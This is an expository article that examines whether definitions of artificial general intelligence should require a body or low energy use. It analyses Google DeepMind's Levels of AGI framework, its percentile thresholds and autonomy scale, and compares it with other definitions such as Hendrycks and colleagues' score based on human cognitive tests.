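# Whether AGI must be embodied and energy-efficient: the Levels of AGI framework and competing definitions

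## The question and the parts of a definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Narrow AI does one job or a few, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Researchers dispute how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform and which people it must match, so they can agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but they did not name a definition.

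The question is whether a definition of AGI should require a body (embodiment) or low energy use (energy efficiency). Most of the argument concerns large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and run in data centres. These models have no bodies and use a great deal of electricity, while a person gets enough energy from a few meals a day. The question can be read in three ways, and evidence for one reading is often not evidence for the others.

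On one reading, a system without a body, or without low energy use, is not AGI, however well it does on tests. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for making generally intelligent agents. They argue partly from the fact that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, humans and other animals, all have bodies. This argument is weak by itself, since those agents are also all made of living cells. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a body is not necessary, but it assumes that computation and energy cost essentially nothing, so it does not address whether AGI must be energy-efficient. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats the body and the energy it uses as parts of a single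 constraint on human intelligence, and concludes that the evidence is not enough to support the strong claim that a disembodied system cannot be generally intelligent. The AI researcher Joscha Bach comes close to claiming that energy efficiency is necessary. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet and use vast computing power for the simplest query.

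A body might be necessary for AGI in two senses. It might be part of what the term means, or a system might need one to become intelligent in the first place. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, allows that a system may need a body to build up the world knowledge for some cognitive tasks, but does not make having one a condition of AGI. These positions are consistent because, if a body is only a way of learning, a system could in principle learn with one, lose it, and keep its abilities.

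A different claim is that a body or low energy use is sufficient for AGI, or at least makes up for weaker ability. Hardly anyone defends sufficiency. A pocket calculator runs on a tiny battery and is superhuman at arithmetic, but nobody thinks it is general. A more serious version is that a machine that reasons somewhat less well, but cooks, cleans and uses little power, might have a better claim to be called AGI than a brilliant one that fills a warehouse. Whether a definition allows this trade-off depends on how it combines its measurements.

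Finally, having a body and being energy-efficient may be qualities worth measuring and reporting alongside AGI, but not part of what makes a system AGI. Morris and colleagues take roughly this view of physical ability, which in their framework adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), treats speed similarly. It recommends measuring response speed across all the abilities it lists, but does not count speed as a cognitive ability, partly because speed depends on hardware and networks. Energy use also depends on hardware, so the same treatment would suit it. One could also hold that AGI requires a body but not energy efficiency, or the reverse.

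### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud was mainly worried about molecular manufacturing, but he also discussed AI as a second technology that could upset the military balance. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence at almost any point in "industrial or military operations". They need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. Several of these jobs are physical, but the AI takes over only the brain's part in them and uses equipment that already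 exists, such as the airplane.

Gubrud's paper had little influence on the term's later use. A few years afterwards, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later became a co-author of both Google DeepMind papers, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's use. Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues give 2001 and 2007. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, say that they are naming a body of work that had no name. Their definition drops Gubrud's reference to brain-like complexity and adds learning. An AGI, for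 them, has some self-understanding and self-control, solves varied problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems that its makers did not foresee.

The term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, and an attempt to return to the older goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. That goal had included physical skills. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. But robots kept struggling with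 doorknobs and laundry while computers advanced quickly in mathematics, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions then dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, researchers excluded physical tasks because machines were bad at them, without first having to show that those tasks were irrelevant to intelligence.

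Two short definitions from this later period are still widely used. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's *Our principles* (2026), a new statement that OpenAI published that April, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term. In September, Business Standard quoted the charter's definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

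A machine could meet Legg's definition of AGI without meeting the charter's, or the reverse. A machine that did every ordinary mental task about as well as an ordinary person would satisfy Legg's definition, but it might outperform hardly anyone at their own job and so fail the charter's. Another could outperform people at most paid work but fail Legg's definition because it was very bad at some everyday mental task that nobody pays for. The charter also requires autonomy, which Legg's definition leaves out.

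### What a definition has to fix

How much must someone say before "this system is AGI" becomes a claim that others can check? Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical answer. He writes the claim as

$$\mathrm{AGI}(\text{agent} \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, \text{budget})$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a family of tasks, $\mu$ is a probability distribution over them (how often each kind of task comes up), $\Pi$ measures performance on a task, and the budget limits the resources the agent may use. According to Majumdar, the claim is undefined, rather than false, if any of these is missing.

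Six parts are more convenient for comparing the definitions people use: the tasks, the level, the reference group, the body, the resources and the combining rule. The tasks and the combining rule cover much of what Majumdar represents with $\mathcal{T}$, $\mu$ and $\Pi$. This list adds the reference group because nearly every definition in use compares machines with people.

The tasks may be cognitive, physical, economic or a mixture. They may also include learning. The roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition, one of nine that Morris and colleagues review, asks that a system be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. In practice, testers use a benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring method, and hope that it represents the rest. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises the reasonable worry that the list of human tasks is endless, and that a system with enough narrow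 skills could pass without having what the definition was meant to capture. The weight given to each task also matters. Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI, if the shift puts weight on tasks where its performance collapses.

The level is how well a system must do those tasks. Definitions often give it as a percentile of a comparison group, so a system at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90% of the people in that group. Levels in use range from merely managing the task, as in Legg's phrase, to performing all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the latter requirement from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar.

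A percentile is meaningful only if the comparison group is known. A program that reads chest X-rays better than 99% of all adults may be worse than most radiologists. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they would judge its English prose against that of fluent, literate English speakers. Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) uses a human scientist as the standard, and Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition appears in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), use a well-educated adult. Majumdar objects to all such comparisons, because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and tools that "human level" has no fixed meaning. This is a good argument against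 leaving the group unnamed, but a weaker one against naming a group and testing a sample of it.

A definition of AGI can require a body indirectly, by including physical tasks, or directly, whatever the tasks. For example, one of five tests proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot. Both kinds of definition need a criterion for what counts as a body. Fellous and colleagues include simulated systems, provided that they sense an environment, act on it and keep an identity over time, so on their account a creature in a realistic virtual world could be embodied. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, much of which is manual, but does not specify whether physical work is included. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company shut its robotics division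 in 2021, but a decision made three years after the charter is weak evidence of what OpenAI originally meant.

Neither Legg's phrase nor the charter mentions resources. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* objects that definitions of this kind "count outputs without counting costs". Other researchers make resource use central to their definitions. The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning benchmarks, defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Energy is one resource among several, and Majumdar's budget, which covers computation, memory, training examples, time and outside tools, does not list it separately. Measuring computation is a poor substitute for measuring energy, since the same calculation can use very different amounts of electricity on different chips. *Can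 machines think efficiently?* (2025) adds energy to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person or machine. Each exchange uses some of a limited supply of energy, which restricts how many questions the interrogator can ask.

Energy is the total amount used, in joules or kilowatt-hours, and power is the rate of use, in watts. A 100-watt computer that runs for ten hours uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. A low-power machine can therefore use more energy than a high-power one on the same job if it takes long enough.

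The combining rule, which turns many results into one verdict, deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose a system scores 0.95 out of 1 on nine equally common tasks and 0.05 on a tenth. Its average is 0.86, which looks excellent. Majumdar also gives a stricter measure, the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small permitted share of tasks. With a permitted share of 5%, this system's result is 0.05, because the task it fails makes up 10% of the total. Raising the permitted share to 10% lifts the same system's result to 0.95.

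The AGI Society describes a ten-task test from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, and decline to set a figure. Another definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, replaces the single verdict with a "multidimensional scorecard". The rule for combining scores also determines whether a body or low energy use can make up for weaker reasoning. They can if a definition averages all the qualities together, but not if it sets a separate minimum for each.

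### Four systems for comparison

Four imaginary systems make it easier to see where definitions part ways.

System A is a model in a data centre. It has expert ability on most cognitive tasks and no body.

System B is the same model controlling a robot over a network. The robot's sensors and motors are in the room where the work is done, while the model runs in the data centre.

System C is a household robot that does its own computing on a 100-watt onboard computer. It is good at chores and poor at unfamiliar thinking tasks.

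System D is also a robot on 100 watts, but it matches skilled adults at both chores and thinking.

A and B have the same mind, but only B has a robot to control. C and D have the same power supply and differ in what they can do with it. A and D are the hardest to compare, because A does better on most cognitive tasks, while D has a body and a power limit that A lacks.

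## How the Levels of AGI framework classifies a system

The Levels of AGI framework grades AI systems on a scale instead of judging only whether they are AGI. Morris and colleagues first posted it in 2023, hoping it would give researchers and policymakers a common language for AI, as the levels of driving automation have for self-driving cars. They reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI, drew from them six principles that they think any definition should satisfy, and built the scale to follow those principles; their paper reports no experiment.

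### The six principles and what they exclude

The broadest principle is that a definition of AGI should focus on capabilities, meaning what a system can accomplish, rather than on the processes inside it. This excludes any requirement that an AGI think the way people do, be conscious or have feelings. It also excludes the part of Gubrud's 1997 definition about rivalling the brain's complexity. Morris and colleagues argue for the principle partly on practical grounds, because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. They also point to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which perform well without learning as humans do. In a footnote, they add that measurements of process may become relevant to future definitions as researchers get better at interpreting the inner workings of networks.

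A definition should also cover both generality and performance. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that current language models were already AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but reply that a model that is not reliably correct when it writes code or does mathematics does not yet perform those tasks well enough. High performance is also not enough without generality. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, but it can do only that task.

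The third principle requires only cognitive and metacognitive tasks, so a system does not need a robot body to count as AGI. However vast its knowledge, it must have metacognitive abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks and to tell when it needs help.

Under the Levels of AGI framework, a system qualifies as AGI if it can demonstrate the tasks at the required level, even if nobody ever deploys it. This excludes definitions based on how many jobs AI has taken over, because laws, ethical objections or public hostility could keep a capable system out of the workplace.

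The fifth principle is that tests should have ecological validity, a term from psychology for how closely a test resembles real life. They should consist of tasks that people value, including for social or artistic reasons. A benchmark may not qualify if researchers chose it because a computer can mark it easily.

Finally, a definition should describe the path to AGI, not just the endpoint. Definitions that seem to conflict can then sit at different points on one scale. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at their lowest AGI level, Legg's and Shanahan's at the second and the OpenAI charter's at the fourth. The last placement is debatable because the charter asks for systems that "outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. A system that beats the median worker in most jobs would arguably meet that standard, which would put the charter's definition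 closer to the second level.

### The levels

The framework classifies a system on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance has five levels, plus a Level 0 for things that are not AI. Generality has two categories: Narrow, which covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and General, which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. The examples below come from Morris and colleagues (2023), who called the placements approximate.

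| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | Competent AGI: none |
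| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI: none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI: none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI): none |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", a name that still appears in papers that cite the early version. Morris and colleagues now call it "Exceptional", following *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025). That paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. Shah and colleagues use Level 4 to define its scope, planning for systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults and leaving the novel risks of superintelligence for later work.

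The framework sets several thresholds for AGI, so whether a system qualifies depends on which level is meant. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches what most earlier writers meant by "AGI". Calling a system "Emerging AGI" is a much weaker claim.

The framework compares a system with an unskilled person at Level 1, with adults who have the relevant skill at Levels 2 to 4, and with everybody at Level 5. The rule for Levels 2 to 4 leaves room for interpretation.

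Suppose that of 1,000 adults, 100 can write computer programs and 20 of those do it for a living. An AI system programs better than the 900 who cannot program and 70 of the 100 who can, but worse than every professional. It is at the 97th percentile of all adults, which would make it Expert. Among people who can program, it is at the 70th percentile, which would make it Competent. Among professionals it comes last, which would make it Emerging. The rule excludes the comparison with all adults, but either of the other two could apply because the rule does not define how much skill a person needs to be included in the sample.

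Morris and colleagues do not always follow their rule of comparing systems with skilled adults. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people are not skilled at drawing, so a comparison with adults who are might have given a lower level.

### A worked classification

A general system earns a level by reaching that level's percentile on most cognitive tasks. It may do better on some of them. Let $q_i$ be the system's percentile on task $i$, let $n$ be the number of tasks, and let $t_L$ be the percentile for level $L$, which is 50, 90 or 99. The system reaches level $L$ if

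$$\frac{\text{number of tasks with } q_i \ge t_L}{n} \ge p$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks that counts as "most". The percentiles come from the framework. The value of $p$ does not, because Morris and colleagues decline to set one.

The following scores are for an imaginary system. Each percentile compares the system with adults who have the skill. The system does at least as well as an unskilled person on every task.

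| Task | Percentile | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Solving algebra problems | 99 | Exceptional |
| Writing a computer program | 97 | Expert |
| Writing a short essay | 96 | Expert |
| Translating a letter | 94 | Expert |
| Summarising a contract | 93 | Expert |
| Answering factual questions | 91 | Expert |
| Reading a complicated chart | 72 | Competent |
| Planning a month-long project | 61 | Competent |
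| Learning an unfamiliar board game | 55 | Competent |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 | Emerging |

Six of the ten scores are at or above the 90th percentile, and nine are at or above the 50th. If "most" means six tasks out of ten, this system is an Expert AGI. If it means nine, the system is a Competent AGI. If it means all ten, the system is only an Emerging AGI, the same level as the chatbots of 2023. The same scores can therefore put the system at any of these three levels, because the framework doesn't specify what proportion of tasks counts as "most".

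The paper's wording does not settle the matter. The levels require a minimum performance on "most" tasks, and the paper later says that testers can, for practical purposes, credit a system with a level if it passes the majority of a benchmark at that level. Six out of ten would satisfy both phrases. But Morris and colleagues also expect the eventual requirement to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, which suggests something closer to nine. They add that one can show a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Read literally, that is close to requiring all ten.

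They stop short of 100% because individual people are also uneven and are still generally intelligent. This is reasonable, but when every percentile comes from skilled adults, a strict proportion and a list of specialised tasks make "Competent AGI" a level that hardly any individual human could match. If people had all ten of the skills in the table and, for simplicity, being good at one had no bearing on being good at another, each person would have an even chance of being in the top half on any given task. About 38% of them would reach the 50th percentile on six or more tasks, about 1% on nine or more, and about 0.1% on all ten. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true figures for nine and ten would be higher, but most people cannot program or translate at all.

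Morris and colleagues graded ChatGPT by judgement, without a benchmark. In September 2023 they estimated that the leading language models were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore called the models Emerging AGI. That grade describes the models of 2023, and a later section considers where the models of 2026 would fall.

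### What the framework leaves open

The proportion is one of several gaps that Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They do not propose a benchmark, because they think the job is very complex and should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. They say a benchmark should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the learning of new skills. They lean towards including dangerous abilities such as deception, provided testers keep the tests contained. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, they want a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding tasks.

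Adding tasks can change a system's grade even when testers learn nothing new from them. Suppose an Expert grade requires Expert scores on two thirds of the tasks, and the imaginary system has them on only six out of ten, including "writing a computer program". Testers then replace that task with four separate ones, writing, debugging, testing and documenting code, and the system scores above the 90th percentile on all four. It now has Expert scores on nine tasks out of 13, or 69%, and passes. The framework contains no rule for deciding what counts as one task.

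It is also unclear whether some tasks are compulsory. The third principle makes metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality, but Morris and colleagues later leave open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks to reach a given level. The imaginary system did worst at knowing when to ask for help. If it must reach a level's percentile on that task to qualify for the level, it stays at Emerging, however small the proportion of tasks required overall.

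Morris and colleagues also leave open which tools the people in the comparison may use. A person can answer factual questions better with a search engine than without one, so this choice affects an AI system's percentile. They suggest that the choice may vary by task and should reflect real life. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it may be more useful to compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids than with drivers who have none. Burnell and colleagues later recommended testing the AI system together with its built-in tools and giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

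Whoever fills these gaps will influence which systems count as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the choice of people, tasks and testing conditions largely determines a definition's verdict, and that the authority to make and revise those choices deserves as much scrutiny as the definition itself. On this view, a criterion is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from a particular verdict, though that does not make it false. This concern applies to Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of system that its framework grades. The framework gave the company's own models the lowest AGI grade in 2023, which is hardly self-serving. But because it leaves the proportion unset, any company could choose a favourable one later.

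### Is generality all or nothing?

A system in the table is either Narrow or General. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call this a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They argue that governments need to know how general a system is in order to forecast its effects, because a system that works in many fields can spread problems between them, while the effects of a specialised one are easier to contain.

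Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels above zero. At G.1, a system masters one specific task and cannot transfer that ability even to closely related tasks. At G.2, it masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games. At G.3, it operates successfully in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. They rate AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

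This scale separates systems that the two-column table puts in the same column. AlphaGo and the Waymo car would both be Narrow in the table, although driving requires a much larger set of abilities than Go. But the scale has no percentiles. A system must "master" its tasks at the lower levels and "successfully operate" at the higher ones, with no stated standard for either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets the same generality rating as ChatGPT-3.5, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit it with stronger reasoning and longer sequences of action, which they record on other scales. G.4 does set a threshold of more than half of all domains, but a system that covers 51% gets the same rating as one that covers 99%.

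Morris and colleagues partly answer the criticism by defining generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, since that range can be wider or narrower. They also hold that physical ability increases a system's generality, which would make no sense if generality were all or nothing. Under this definition, the imaginary system above could be rated Competent on 90% of tasks, Expert on 60% and Exceptional on 10%. So the objection applies to the table's two columns but not to the underlying definition. For example, a system with Expert scores on four of the ten tasks and no ability at the other six does more than a clearly scoped set of tasks, but its range is hardly wide, so the table has no obvious place for it.

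Legg, who co-wrote the framework, has since described a scale that grades breadth more directly and doesn't use percentiles of skilled adults. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, up to devising new scientific theories or composing symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that.

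Gabriel also worked with two of the framework's creators, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe, on a more detailed answer. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose publishing a system's whole jagged profile, meaning its strengths and weaknesses relative to people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The resulting z-score is how many standard deviations the system is above or below the human average. They cap it, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one exceptionally good result does not outweigh the rest.

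The worked example compares two earlier Google models with people on two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score was (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. If human scores follow a bell curve, those results are at about the 98th and 15th percentiles. If the people tested count as skilled, the model was Expert at the mathematics and below Competent at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores were 2.29 and 0.47, which would make it Expert and Competent.

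A "jaggedness index" then condenses the profile into one number, the standard deviation of the z-scores. It fell from 1.50 for the older model to 0.91 for the newer one, because the newer model had improved most where the older one was weak. Two tasks are far too few to judge either model, and Morris, Altman and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration. They also describe the mathematics baseline as expert and the puzzle baseline simply as human, so the two human samples differ. A low index does not establish generality, since a system that was equally bad at every task would score zero. The index is therefore informative only alongside the average.

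### Autonomy is a separate scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a scale of its own, which describes how a person and an AI system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Systems likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | none needed |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert Narrow AI; Emerging AGI |
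| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Expert Narrow AI; Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI; ASI |

The word "Expert" appears on both scales with different meanings. On the performance scale it is a percentile, and here it is a role.

The right-hand column contains predictions from 2023, not definitions. A more capable system can be given more autonomy, but people still choose how much to give it. A school might want pupils to write without AI, and a hospital might let a very capable system advise but not prescribe. Neither choice would change what the system can do. If the AGI level included autonomy, as the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter does, a company could lower a model's level by adding a step that requires a person's approval.

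Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings support keeping the two separate. Their autonomy scale runs from A.0 to A.5 and measures how much a system does without oversight. They rate the Waymo car higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy (A.4 versus A.2) but lower on generality (G.2 versus G.3). Feng and colleagues make a similar argument, that designers can set autonomy independently of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents. Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches.

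The framework does not completely separate performance from autonomy. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent knows when to consult a person, and they also list that ability among the metacognitive tasks for an AGI benchmark. A system without it would score lower on performance and be a poor candidate for autonomy.

### Why energy use would not change the level

Neither the framework's levels nor its autonomy scale accounts for energy use, computing power or running costs, and Morris and colleagues do not discuss whether they should. What follows is therefore an inference from their principles.

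A percentile ranks what a system produces. If two systems give identical answers to every question, they have identical percentiles, even if one runs on a laptop and the other needs a power station. Energy use seems to be part of the process that produces a performance, and Morris and colleagues praise OpenAI's definition for ignoring that mechanism.

The principle of potential over deployment also implies that a system need not be energy-efficient to qualify. A system that can do the tasks qualifies even if nobody deploys it, and a very high electricity bill is a reason not to deploy a system, not evidence that it can't do the tasks. This inference is a little less secure because the obstacles Morris and colleagues name are legal, social and ethical, which they call non-technical, while energy cost is partly technical. Still, they reason that ability and use are different things, and that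 applies to expensive systems as well as illegal ones.

On this reading, System A from the previous section, the data-centre model with expert ability on most cognitive tasks, would be an Expert AGI if those tasks made up the required proportion. System D, the 100-watt robot that matches skilled adults at thinking and chores, would be a Competent AGI. Its low power use would not affect its classification, and its physical skills would add to its generality without raising its level.

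A footnote in the paper allows for measurements of process in future definitions, but it concerns research into how networks reach their answers, and energy use reveals very little about that. Energy use could still affect a system's grade, but only by limiting how well the system performs. Morris and colleagues observe that DALL-E 2, though Expert in theory, may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance, not idealised performance. Cost can create the same kind of gap. Suppose a model reaches the 92nd percentile when it computes for an hour on each problem, but only the 60th in the few seconds that its owner can afford to offer customers. It would be graded Competent as deployed, even though it has the potential to perform at the Expert level.

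Energy could also affect a system's level if the tasks themselves included energy limits. For example, a task could require a system to search a collapsed building for survivors on one battery charge, a limit that might well matter to a rescue team. The principle of ecological validity would favour including such limits wherever real tasks have them, just as a chess game has a clock. But few of the cognitive tasks that the framework covers have an energy limit, so for most of them the level would stay the same however much energy the system used.

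## Definitions built from human cognitive tests

The Levels of AGI framework has no agreed list of tasks. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which tasks measure human intelligence, and AI researchers have begun to borrow from their work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses human tests to give a system a single score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to report ten results side by side.

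### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues call a system AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which most major IQ tests now follow. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding test scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who remember lists of words well also tend to remember stories well, so both abilities come under memory. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities like these under broad abilities such as memory, and puts general intelligence at the top because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

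Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
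| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
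| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The points in each domain are split among narrower abilities. In reasoning, deduction is worth two points, induction four, theory of mind (working out what other people believe) two, planning one and adaptation (discovering an unstated rule from feedback) one. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of seven out of ten.

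GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 in the three domains closest to school subjects (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) and 28 out of 70, or 40%, in the other seven. Having three such domains on the list therefore raises language models' scores. If the three were counted as one domain, GPT-5's average would be 47%.

Newer models would probably score higher, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored at least 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC-AGI-3 is a different test, but it also requires a system to discover rules by trying things, as it explores unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions.

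Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but leave the scoring to people rather than a program. Graders judge whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. A company therefore can't raise its score just by training a model on a fixed set of questions. But two graders may give the same system different scores, and the published totals have no margin of error.

The "well-educated adult" is a stricter standard than the name suggests. A score of 100% requires mastery of every domain, which is much more than a college degree requires. It also requires sight and hearing, so a brilliant blind person would lose the points for visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues don't require a body, and they leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Yet they graded GPT-4 as a system that could not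 take in images or sound, and it lost 28 points on tasks that need them: ten for visual processing, ten for auditory processing and eight for working memory. Burnell and colleagues are more flexible, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

The total is a plain average, so a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point missing from memory. This affects how close a system seems to AGI, but not whether it qualifies, because a score of 100% requires full marks in every domain. A lower threshold would let a system qualify despite some gaps. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) forecasts when a system will score above 95%. Such a system could still be missing four of the ten points for long-term memory storage. Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

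Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, but in an average, high scores can offset low ones. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, comes closer to the comparison. It gives GPT-5 a result of zero because GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage.

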